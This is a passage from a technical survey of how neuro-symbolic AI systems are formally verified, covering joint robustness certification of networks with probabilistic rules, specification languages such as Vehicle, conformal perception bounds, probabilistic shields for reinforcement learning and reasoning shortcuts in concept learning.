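Choi and colleagues had reported a much closer result on the same task, with 23.5 per cent for their own method, CTSketch, and 25.6 per cent for DeepSoftLog, although they trained on sums alone. In their tests, DeepSoftLog needed more than 20 minutes per epoch, compared with one or two seconds for CTSketch. DeepSoftLog timed out on sums of more than 16 single digits, to which the carry rule does not directly apply. It also timed out on pairs of 256-digit numbers, which CASPER and CTSketch could still handle.

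## Can the network and the rules be proved robust together?

The guarantees discussed so far take the concept extractor's output probabilities as given. Guaranteeing robustness means proving that no small change to the pixels alters the conclusion, which requires analysing the network and the reasoning layer as one system.

### Verifying a network alone

Researchers first studied this question for ordinary classifiers. A network *f* is robust at an image *x* if

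*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, as in *(Local) Robustness of MNIST dataset*, a guide to the verification tool CAISAR. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and *ε* is 0.01, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to 0.01, independently of the others. Testing can cover thousands of these images, but a proof has to cover all of them, and there are infinitely many.

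A classifier scores each possible answer and returns the one with the highest score. The proof therefore concerns the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus a rival's. If the smallest margin over all permitted images is positive for every rival, the network is robust at *x*.

Finding the smallest margin is hard because most networks contain many ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged (on) and replace a negative one with 0 (off). If we knew which ReLUs were on and which were off, the rest of a simple network would be weighted sums, and linear programming would find the smallest margin quickly. But *k* undecided ReLUs have 2ᵏ on/off combinations. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange repair an earlier proof that the problem is NP-complete and trace the difficulty to units such as ReLUs, not to the choice of input.

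Exact solvers search through these combinations. Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a variable *d* that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, its output *y* must satisfy

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≤ *u* × *d*, *y* ≤ *z* − *l* × (1 − *d*).

Setting *d* = 1 forces *y* = *z*, and setting *d* = 0 forces *y* = 0. The solver then minimises the margin under these constraints. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic, instead looks for a permitted image that changes the answer. If there is none, the network is robust.

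Both methods are sound, meaning that whatever they certify is true, and complete, meaning that they can certify every true property, but they are too slow for large networks with image inputs.

Interval bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. It replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. To find the lower end of a weighted sum's range, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The whole method takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

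The ranges always contain the true values, so a positive lower bound on the margin is a proof, but a negative one is inconclusive. Suppose a pixel *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the score for "stop" is *x* + 0.1 and the score for "go" is *x*. "Stop" always wins by 0.1. But interval bound propagation gives "stop" a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and "go" a range of 0.4 to 0.6, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. This bound uses *x* = 0.4 for "stop" and *x* = 0.6 for "go", although *x* is the same pixel in both scores. This is called the dependency problem, and according to *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, it can make the ranges unmanageably wide as the number of layers grows.

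### Joining the network to the rules

Manginas and colleagues extend this method to probabilistic neuro-symbolic systems. Existing verifiers can process the operations in an arithmetic circuit, so the researchers connect the networks' outputs to the circuit's inputs and export everything as a single graph in ONNX, a standard file format for networks. The verifier auto_LiRPA then calculates a range for the final probability directly from the permitted changes to the pixels. Earlier methods for hybrid systems verified networks together with control logic or programs, but not with probabilistic reasoning.

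Their driving system shows what happens inside the circuit. The probability that the outputs of its two networks satisfy the rules is

*p* = (1 − car)(1 − red) × accelerate + brake.

Suppose that, over all permitted changes to the image, "red" ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, "car" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "accelerate" from 0.2 to 0.4. Since "brake" is always 1 − accelerate, it ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, and the formula becomes

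*p* = 1 − accelerate × [1 − (1 − car)(1 − red)].

This is lowest when all three values are at their highest, which gives 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.612. It is highest when all three are at their lowest, which gives 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.83.

Interval arithmetic on the original formula ignores the constraint that the values for accelerating and braking must add up to 1. The product ranges from 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006 to 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. Adding the range for "brake" gives 0.606 to 0.86. The lower bound combines 0.2 for accelerating with 0.6 for braking, which add up to only 0.8.

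Both lower bounds exceed the robustness threshold of 0.5, so both calculations certify the image. But if "accelerate" ranged from 0.1 to 0.51, the exact lower bound would be 0.505 and interval arithmetic would give 0.493, so a verifier using interval arithmetic would fail to certify a robust image.

Rearranging the formula can prevent this loss. In the second version, each quantity appears only once, so interval arithmetic also gives the exact range, 0.612 to 0.83. Both versions give the same probability for any single image, but an engineer can prove tighter bounds with the second.

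### How hard are exact bounds?

A circuit's output probability is linear in each concept probability when the others stay fixed. Its lowest and highest values therefore occur at corners, where every concept probability is at one end of its range. With *n* concept probabilities there are 2ⁿ corners. Five handwritten digits with ten possible values each have 50 probabilities and about 10¹⁵ corners, though a good solver can avoid checking most of them.

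A corner search is exact only for the ranges it is given. If it treated "accelerate" and "brake" as two separate ranges in the example, it would also return 0.606 to 0.86, because the corners would include the impossible pair.

Without compilation, each corner also requires a weighted model count. Manginas and colleagues showed in the first version of their paper that finding exact bounds this way is NP^#P-hard. In the published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), they showed that a yes-or-no form of the core calculation is NP^PP-complete.

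PP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of the possible settings of a formula's variables satisfy it. NP^PP adds a choice before this count. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) gives the standard example, E-MAJSAT, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the variables can be set so that most settings of the rest satisfy the formula. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* compares this to searching for a good plan when judging each plan requires a calculation over probabilities.

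The robustness question has the same two parts. Suppose small changes to an image can move "brake" anywhere between 0 and 1, while "red light" and "car in front" stay at 0.5. Finding the worst case means choosing a value for "brake" and then counting the combinations of light and car that satisfy the rules. If the car brakes, all four do. If it accelerates, only one does, so the probability of satisfying the rules falls to 0.25.

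The two results refer to the same complexity class. NP^#P and NP^PP are equal because, although PP only compares a count with a threshold, repeated comparisons can determine the exact count. Unlike "hard", "complete" also means that the problem belongs to the class, so the newer result also sets an upper limit on the difficulty of the yes-or-no version.

Compiling the rules into a circuit in advance removes the counting from each check, but choosing among the corners is still an NP-hard problem that must be solved for every image. Interval arithmetic avoids this problem because it passes through the circuit only once.

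### Results on sums of digits

Manginas and colleagues first tested their method on sums of handwritten digits. They trained a small network on labelled digits, and it reached 98 per cent accuracy at reading them. They then compared two ways of certifying the sum. One uses interval bounds for both the network and the circuit. The other uses interval bounds for the network and Gurobi, an exact optimisation program, for the circuit. The table gives the results for *ε* = 0.001. The bounds shown are average bounds on the probability of the correct sum.

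| Digits | Certified, intervals throughout | Bounds | Certified, exact symbolic part | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 0.871–0.982 | 90.60% | 0.871–0.981 |
| 3 | 86.11% | 0.815–0.974 | 86.17% | 0.815–0.972 |
| 4 | 81.21% | 0.763–0.965 | 81.33% | 0.764–0.962 |
| 5 | 76.67% | 0.716–0.958 | 78.31% | 0.731–0.928 |

Even with five digits, exact symbolic reasoning certified only about 33 more of the 2,000 sums. The certified share falls as digits are added, mainly because the network has to read every digit correctly under all permitted changes. If digits pass or fail independently, a certified share of 90.60 per cent for two digits implies about 78.1 per cent for five, which is close to the result with exact reasoning.

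The exact symbolic part took far longer. With six digits, it finished fewer than 5 per cent of the cases within 72 hours, even though Gurobi could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used one. At *ε* = 0.01, it finished no cases with five or six digits.

Neither column gives the true share of robust sums, because both methods rely on interval bounds for the network. An exact verifier could find that share in principle, but Marabou, an established SMT-based tool, needed 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone. It could not run on the whole system because it did not support some operations, including softmax.

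With other rules, the conclusion can be more robust than the concepts behind it. Suppose exactly one of a traffic light's two lamps, red or green, must be lit. A small change to the image can lower the network's probability for red to 0.4, but the probability for green never exceeds 0.05. If the system multiplies the probabilities, discards the impossible combinations and rescales the rest, the probability of red is at least

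(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.93.

The network alone would no longer detect the red light, but the system with the rule still would. This benefit depends on the bound for green. If the same change could also raise green to 0.6, the probability of red could fall to 0.31.

### Less than one grey level

The second test used 3,143 dashcam images from ROAD-R, each with 240 × 320 pixels and three colour channels. One network detected red lights and cars in front with 97.2 per cent accuracy, and the other chose between moving and stopping with 96.3 per cent accuracy. Both networks had six layers and learned from labels. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image.

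Judging these results requires knowing how large the permitted changes are, but Manginas and colleagues do not state the scale of their pixel values. On the common scale from 0 to 1, a camera that records 256 brightness levels per colour has steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. The middle column gives *ε* as a fraction of one such step, here called a grey level.

| *ε* | Share of one grey level | Certified images |
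|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1/392 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 1/78 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 1/39 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 1/8 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 1/4 | 0% |

If the researchers used another common scale, such as −1 to 1 or 0 to 255, the permitted changes would be even smaller in grey levels. Two different images with 256 levels per colour must differ by at least one level somewhere, so the original is the only such image within any of these distances. The same is true of the digits at *ε* = 0.001. The certificates therefore do not cover even a one-level change in the brightness of the stored image, although smaller differences can arise later, for example when software shrinks a larger frame by averaging pixels.

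For the digits, the researchers also ran the method at *ε* = 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels. They reported running times for this distance but not the share of certified sums.

At *ε* = 0.0005, the verifier failed to certify almost 94 per cent of the images, but some or all of them may still be robust, so the low certified shares do not prove that the driving networks are fragile. An attack could find actual failures by searching for changes that lower *p* to 0.5 or less, but the reported results contain only the verifier's bounds.

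Most of the looseness in the bounds accumulates in the networks, which receive 230,400 values per image. The rules add little because their circuit is tiny, and Manginas and colleagues found almost the same results when they calculated its bounds exactly. Larger certified distances would require either tighter bounds on the networks or certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. The researchers expect certified training to help substantially but leave it to future work.

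### What the driving certificate covers

The certificate only keeps the probability of satisfying the rules above 0.5, which is a weak requirement. Suppose the networks give 0.9 for accelerating, 0.4 for a red light and 0.2 for a car in front. The probability of satisfying the rules is then

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.532.

If this were the worst case, the image would pass even though the car would accelerate despite a 40 per cent chance that the light is red. A higher threshold would exclude such cases, and the verifier could apply it to the same bounds.

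No threshold can detect an error that both networks share. For example, a light may be red while the first network assigns a probability of only 0.02 to "red light" and 0.02 to "car in front", and the second assigns 0.95 to accelerating. The computed probability of satisfying the rules is then 0.96, so the image may well be certified.

The certified shares do not describe ordinary driving, because Manginas and colleagues kept only frames in which the car was moving with no red light and no stopped car ahead, or had stopped with at least one of them present. This excluded frames in which the car stops only for a pedestrian, or passes a red light meant for another lane. In the second case, correct outputs from both networks would break the stated rule. They also took a frame every two seconds and split the frames into training and test sets, so some test images may closely resemble training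 images from the same video.

The certificate also covers only small changes to pixel values, though any number of pixels may change. It therefore does not cover a sticker on a traffic light, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. It applies only to images close to the one checked, so a new scene needs a new check.

### Tighter bounds and other questions

Some newer methods get tighter bounds on networks by accepting a small risk of error. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* estimates which values a network's units can reach, and reports certified distances up to 3.31 times as large as those of related work. Its bounds are sound only with a stated probability. Even if the full gain carried over to the driving system, the certified distance would grow from 0.0005 to about 0.0017, still less than half a grey level.

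*Probabilistic* verification often means calculating how likely a failure is when inputs follow a known distribution, rather than checking whether any permitted input causes one. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* reports that its method cuts the time for several such problems from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. In Manginas and colleagues' work, by contrast, only the output is a probability, and the pixels may take any values within the permitted distance, however unlikely.

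Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner address properties that should hold for all inputs, not just those near a particular image. They point out that a verifier of such properties would also check meaningless inputs that never occur. Their system, VeriFlow, uses a model of the data to restrict the search to a distribution of interest. Its proofs therefore also depend on how well that model represents the real world.

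A sound proof may not hold for a deployed system if the computer's arithmetic differs from the arithmetic the verifier analysed. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can matter. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Such differences are usually tiny, but so are the distances certified for the driving system. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) discusses the challenges of verifying deployed networks.

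EVENFLOW, a European research project on forecasting events from data streams, has continued work on joint verification. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists end-to-end verification of neuro-symbolic systems among the project's results. The project's open-source toolkit is intended for event prediction in areas such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a different approach for vehicles and robots that contain very large models. They argue that verifying such models directly faces severe problems of scale, and that it is often unclear what property to prove. They would instead verify smaller components and the interfaces between them, with explicit assumptions about the perception network's output. Those assumptions need separate evidence,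 because a proof about the reasoning layer does not cover images for which the network violates them.

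## Can a program or controller that relies on a network be proved to meet a specification?

"The car brakes for pedestrians" is a clear requirement, but nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes the same problem for stop signs. A definition would have to cover every position, shape, angle and colour in which a sign can appear. Anyone with such a definition could program the detector directly, without machine learning. Robustness proofs avoid the problem because they only compare a network's outputs on similar images, whatever the images depict.

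### Networks inside the specification

Xie and colleagues use a second network to define the concept. Suppose a network *f* steers a car by choosing between left, right, accelerate and decelerate. A developer trains another network, *g*, only to detect stop signs, and writes the property as

{*x*₁ = *x*₂}  *y*₁ ← *f*(*x*₁) ∧ *y*₂ ← *g*(*x*₂)  {*y*₂ = yes → *y*₁ = decelerate}.

The first pair of braces contains the precondition, which here requires both networks to receive the same image. The middle part runs the networks, and the last part states what must be true of their outputs. To prove the property, a program translates both networks into constraints, and an exact solver checks that *f* slows down for every image that *g* labels as a stop sign.

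The researchers tested three kinds of property on handwritten digits and on ten types of German traffic sign:

- If *g* detects a certain class, *f* outputs that class.
- If an image resembles the training data and *f* assigns it to a class, *f* does so with high confidence. Here *g* is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which works well on familiar images and badly on strange ones.
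- Two networks with different designs give almost the same outputs.

None of the digit networks satisfied any of these properties. The traffic-sign networks all satisfied the first property but failed the other two. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties, and they suspect that the traffic-sign networks satisfied the first because the images were only 16 × 16 pixels. All the networks were tiny, with at most 35 units per hidden layer.

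The traffic-sign proof covers every possible image of that size, far more than a robustness proof, which covers only images close to a given one. But if *g* never outputs "yes", every controller satisfies a property of this kind. The published results do not include the accuracy of the specification networks, so the successful proofs are hard to interpret.

The autoencoder made the solver's counterexamples for the digits look like digits instead of random noise, so a developer could learn something from them.

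The proof is certain, but it covers only the agreement between *f* and *g*. If *g* misses stop signs that are partly covered with snow, the property requires nothing of the car at those signs. If *f* misses them too, the proof still succeeds, but the car drives past them. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training *g* on different data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could publish reference networks. These measures make shared errors less likely, but only tests on labelled images can show how well *g* detects real signs.

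### The embedding gap

People can write a specification themselves if the inputs are measurements instead of images. They then face a different problem, because a network rarely receives a measurement in its original form. A program might take a position in metres, rescale it to a number between 0 and 1, run the network and convert the output back. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, write such a program as *s*(*u* ∘ *f* ∘ *e*), where *e* converts the inputs, *f* is the network, *u* converts the outputs and *s* is the ordinary code around them. They divide the proof into three parts:

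1. The program *s* is safe if the component it calls has a property Φ, which people state in real units such as metres.
2. The component has Φ if the network inside it has a property Ξ, stated in terms of the network's own inputs and outputs.
3. The actual network *f* has Ξ.

Proof assistants, programs that check a person's proof step by step, are good at the first part but bad at the third. The largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had a few hundred units, whereas specialised verifiers can handle up to millions.

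Neither tool suits the second part. Network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code, and a proof assistant would require someone to write Ξ by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs with no obvious meaning. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Developers usually write the specification three times, once each for training, the verifier and the proof assistant, and have to judge informally whether the versions match.

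Vehicle is a language in which users write a specification once, in real-world units. Its compiler translates the specification into a training loss, queries for the verifier Marabou and code for the proof assistant Agda.

### A car in a cross-wind

In Daggitt and colleagues' example, a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a cross-wind pushes it sideways. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A small network receives the current reading *x* and the previous reading *y*, and outputs a change *c*(*x*, *y*) in the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car always stays on the road, within 3 metres of the centre line.

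The first part of the proof concerns the car's motion. At each step, the position changes by the velocity plus the wind speed, and the network then adjusts the velocity. Daggitt and colleagues prove in Agda that the car stays on the road if, for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

|*c*(*x*, *y*) + 2*x* − *y*| < 1.25.

The expression 2*x* − *y* is the position the car would reach next if it moved as far again as it did between the last two readings. The network must approximately cancel this movement. For example, if the current reading is 1 and the previous one was 0.5, then 2*x* − *y* is 1.5, and the velocity must change by between −2.75 and −0.25.

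Working through the equations of motion shows where the 1.25 comes from. The car's next distance from the centre is at most the sum of four quantities:

- the network's remaining error, which is below 1.25
- the change in the wind, at most 1
- twice the error of the current reading, at most 0.5
- the error of the previous reading, at most 0.25.

The total is below 3, which is half the width of the road. The next reading is therefore within 3.25, so the same argument applies at every later step.

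The second part translates the condition into the network's own numbers. The program rescales each reading with (*x* + 4)/8, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. If *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the rescaled readings and *y*₀ is the output, the condition becomes

2.75 < *y*₀ + 16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ < 5.25.

Vehicle does this conversion automatically. The result is hard to recognise as a statement about a road, so people should write and check the version in metres.

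For the third part, Marabou searches for inputs that violate the upper limit and then for inputs that violate the lower one. If it finds any, Vehicle converts them back into metres. If it finds none, the network has the required property.

The last task is to combine the results in Agda. A realistic network is too large to represent there, so Agda treats it as an unknown function and uses Vehicle to check whether a stored verification result exists. Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file, so if somebody retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version.

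Vehicle can also turn the same condition into a training penalty that measures how far the network is from satisfying it. As with other penalties, the verifier still has to check the trained network.

The resulting guarantee holds with certainty for every sequence of winds and sensor errors within the stated limits. A single change in the wind of 1.5 would invalidate it. It also depends on the model of the car's motion, on the correctness of Marabou and Vehicle, and on the assumption that the network calculates with exact real numbers, although computers round. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that Vehicle translates specifications correctly for training and for Marabou, but have not proved this for its export to Agda. They describe the example as a toy and say that Vehicle does not easily apply to computer vision, where clear specifications are missing.

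### Proofs that travel with the program

When Vehicle reports that the network passed, Agda accepts the report without checking the evidence. This is a weakness, because network verifiers contain bugs and make rounding errors, which attackers can exploit. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes a remedy, based on an older idea from programming, in which the verifier produces a certificate and a much simpler program checks it.

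Marabou's search splits into cases, and a proof requires a contradiction in every one. The certificate records the tree of cases and, for each final case, multipliers that combine its inequalities into a contradiction. For example, suppose a case requires *a* ≥ 2, *b* ≥ *a* + 1 and *b* ≤ 2.5. If all three are written with "≥" and added with multiplier 1, *a* and *b* cancel, leaving 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution. Checking the certificate takes only simple arithmetic, though finding the cases and multipliers may take a long search.

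The checker could contain errors too. Marabou's first checker was written in C++, and nobody had proved it correct. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote one in Imandra, a theorem prover that supports exact arithmetic, and used Imandra to prove it correct. Komendantskaya calls theirs the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

Much of the chain was still missing in 2025. Vehicle did not yet include a certified checker, and it connected to only one verifier and one proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues reported that support for a second assistant, Rocq, was nearly complete. Newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees had no proof certificates.

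Vehicle also could not handle Komendantskaya's own example, in which a car follows another that moves at a constant speed. If the gap closes at speed *v* and the rear car brakes with deceleration *B*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*B*) to avoid a collision. At 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. A safety proof must show that the network always brakes at least as hard as *B* when the gap is larger than this distance. Vehicle rejects this condition because it contains the square of the speed, and Marabou handles only linear conditions. The cars' motion is continuous, so the proof also needs a tool that can reason about differential equations, such as KeYmaera X, to which Vehicle had no interface.

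### Controllers that rely on a camera

The proof for the cross-wind used a known limit on the sensor error. If a network estimates the car's position from camera images, nobody knows the largest error it can make. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, estimate a limit from data and use it in a proof about the car's motion. They describe the system with three equations:

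*x*ₖ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ),  *y*ₖ = *G*(*x*ₖ) + *v*ₖ,  *u*ₖ = *h*(*y*ₖ).

The state *x* contains quantities such as position and speed, and *F* describes how the state changes when the controller takes action *u*. The network estimates *G*(*x*), for instance the position, but its output *y* includes an error *v*. The controller *h* computes the action from *y*. The camera and its images do not appear in the equations, so the proof only has to account for the error.

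Reachability analysis starts with all permitted initial states and calculates, for each later step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps analyzed. A larger error bound allows more possible actions and therefore produces larger sets. This effect builds up with each step, so a bound that is too cautious can make the result useless.

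Perception errors are often larger in some states than in others, for example because images blur at high speed. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the states into *M* regions and give each region its own error bound. They run the system many times and record the largest error in each region during each run. Conformal prediction uses these records to compute a bound for each region that holds throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − *α*/*M*, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − *α*. Each complete run counts as a single example, so the similarity between successive camera images does not invalidate the bounds.

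With more regions, each bound has to fail less often. If *α* is 5 per cent and there are 1,500 calibration runs, the bound for a single region is set at the 1,426th-lowest error. With five regions, each bound may fail only 1 per cent of the time, so it is set at the 1,486th-lowest. But large errors in one region no longer increase the bounds elsewhere. A search algorithm chooses the regions using a separate set of 500 runs. It favours small bounds in states that the system visits often or early, because early errors have more time to build up.

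The test case was a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first gain momentum on the opposite slope. One network estimated the car's position from blurred images, although it was trained on unblurred ones. Another network, which received the true velocity, controlled the car. With seven regions, the largest reachable set over 90 steps had a size of 0.115, on a track 1.8 units long. An earlier method, whose bounds depend on time instead of the car's state, gave 0.225.

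In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) tuned the earlier method with different amounts of data to give it a better chance. Its best result improved to 0.177, still well above 0.115. But the calculation with seven regions took 256 hours, compared with about 48 for the earlier method. Whenever a reachable set overlaps several regions, the program has to follow each part separately. Geng and colleagues developed a way to merge similar parts, which saves time but makes the sets larger. In 2,000 new simulated runs, the errors stayed within the seven-region bounds 95.2 per cent of the time, close to the intended 95 per cent.

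This guarantee is statistical. The car stays inside the calculated sets throughout at least 95 per cent of runs. The only uncertainty is whether the errors stay within their bounds. If they do, the sets are certain to contain the car. If the sets contain no hazard, the car can reach a hazard in at most 5 per cent of runs, and the true rate may be much lower.

The guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are correct and new runs have the same distribution of starting points and perception errors as the calibration runs. New runs must also use the same controller, since another one might take the car into states where the camera performs worse. All the runs with the hill-climbing car were simulated, and Waite and colleagues leave moving from a simulator or laboratory to a deployed system for future work.

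### Shields that reweight actions

A shield controls a system while it operates. Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A conventional shield rejects any action that violates a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) identifies the main drawback as the need for at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. Many such shields also assume the agent's sensors are perfect.

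Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, drop this assumption. Their shield uses a probabilistic logic program to calculate *P*(safe | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* is safe in state *s*. If the agent would normally choose *a* with probability *π*(*a* | *s*), the new probability is

*π*⁺(*a* | *s*) = *P*(safe | *s*, *a*) × *π*(*a* | *s*) / *P*_π(safe | *s*),

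where *P*_π(safe | *s*) is the average safety of the agent's original choices. The calculation resembles the Semantic Probabilistic Layer, but it multiplies by a probability where that layer multiplies by 0 or 1.

In Yang and colleagues' example, a network assigns probability 0.8 to an obstacle in front of a car, 0.2 to one on the left and 0.5 to one on the right. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. To complete the calculation, we assume that steering towards an obstacle always causes a crash and that braking or doing nothing is always safe.

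| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Probability with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Accelerate | 50% | 28% | 26.9% |
| Brake | 10% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Steer left | 10% | 80% | 15.4% |
| Steer right | 20% | 50% | 19.2% |

The probability of a safe action rises from 52 to about 68 per cent, but accelerating is still the most likely action, even though there is probably an obstacle ahead.

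Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never makes the agent less safe in any state. The shielded agent's probability of acting safely equals the average of the actions' squared safety probabilities divided by the average of those probabilities, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. But the guarantee is only relative to the original agent, so the shield changes nothing if all actions are equally dangerous.

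The guarantee also covers only safety as the logic program calculates it. Suppose there is an obstacle in front of the car, but the network gives it a probability of only 0.1. Accelerating then appears safer than the average action, so the shield raises the probability of accelerating from 50 to about 54 per cent. The inequality still holds for the calculated probabilities, but the car is in greater danger.

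During training, Yang and colleagues combine the shield with the semantic loss, −log *P*_π⁺(safe | *s*), to discourage the agent from relying on risky actions that the shield still allows. They prove that training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in all states. Even with perfect information, agents with conventional shields can fail to learn an optimal policy, because they update their behaviour as if the permitted actions had come from their own policy. A camera network does not provide perfect information, so the convergence result does not apply to the car in the example.

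Even when each step is very likely to be safe, the whole journey may not be. If each of 100 steps is independently safe with probability 0.99, the whole journey is safe with probability about 0.37. The logic program can include future steps, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that this may be cumbersome to specify exactly. Zheng and colleagues recommend also monitoring the learned controller and switching to a simpler, verified one when the monitor detects a violation.

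### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar approach for advanced AI in general, called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within that model. Critics object that nobody can model the world accurately enough. An engineer can measure how quickly a cross-wind changes, but there is no comparable limit for how people will respond to an AI's advice. Supporters reply that a model does not have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could happen or specifies how uncertain its predictions are. The cross-wind proof, for example, covers all permitted winds without predicting any of them. However, if a model allows for too many possibilities, there may be no useful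 action that anyone can prove safe. Zheng and colleagues (2026) also rely on explicit world models and specifications in their research agenda for vehicles and robots, but they list writing specifications and making abstractions faithful to reality among the open problems, and they warn against treating a world model as unquestionable truth.

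## Why can a model obey every rule and still get its concepts wrong?

A car that reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops whenever it should, because the traffic rule requires it to stop for both. Its outputs satisfy the rule, so a constraint layer has nothing to correct. A robustness proof can also succeed, because it compares the model's conclusions on similar images, regardless of what the concepts stand for.

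The fault in this car is a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut as a concept extractor that fits the training labels as well as any extractor can, but learns concepts that differ from the true ones. This fit distinguishes shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. If an extractor misses pedestrians in the dark, the model gets some labels wrong, and further training can reduce the error. A shortcut causes no wrong labels in training, so there is no error to push the concepts towards their intended meaning. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) formalizes this by linking shortcuts to the optima of the loss function.

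### The car and the ambulance

Such a confusion becomes dangerous when the rule changes for an emergency. In Marconato and colleagues' original version of the example, an ambulance reuses the car's concepts and is allowed to ignore red lights but not pedestrians. The table shows what happens with an extractor that reports a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian.

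| On the road | Extractor's output | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go (should stop) |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go (should stop) |

In this thought experiment, the car makes the right decision in all four situations, but the ambulance drives towards a pedestrian in two of them. This is why a good record on one task is weak evidence for performance on another.

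Whether a shortcut matters therefore depends on how people use the model. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if the only goal is accurate, rule-abiding labels on data like the training data. A reasoning layer can pick a label that fits the concepts it receives even when those concepts are wrong.

Wrong concepts lead to wrong explanations. If someone asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the model's explanation mentions a red light that isn't there. Later training can also go wrong. If developers add the concept "stop sign" and a rule that the car must stop at one, the extractor may label stop signs as "red light", as it already does with pedestrians.

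Wrong concepts also make formal verification less useful. The extractor in the table never activates "pedestrian", so a proof that the ambulance stops whenever this concept is active would not cover any situation on the road.

### Counting the shortcuts

One can count the shortcuts in a task without training anything. The method compares true symbolic states with learned ones and leaves out the images. A remapping *α* takes each true state *s* to the state *α*(*s*) that the extractor outputs for images of *s*. If *β*(*s*) is the label that the rules assign to *s*, the remapping fits the training labels when

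*β*(*α*(*s*)) = *β*(*s*) for every state *s* in the training data.

The intended remapping, *α*(*s*) = *s*, always fits. Every other remapping that fits is a shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is

Σ 𝟙[*β*(*α*(*s*)) = *β*(*s*) for every *s* in the data] − 1,

where the sum runs over all remappings the network can learn, and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This formula counts only deterministic shortcuts, in which the extractor assigns all its probability to one state.

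In the driving task, three states require "stop": a pedestrian, a red light, or both. For each one, the extractor can output any of the three without changing the label. Only the clear road requires "go", so the extractor has to get it right. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 remappings that fit the labels, of which 26 are shortcuts.

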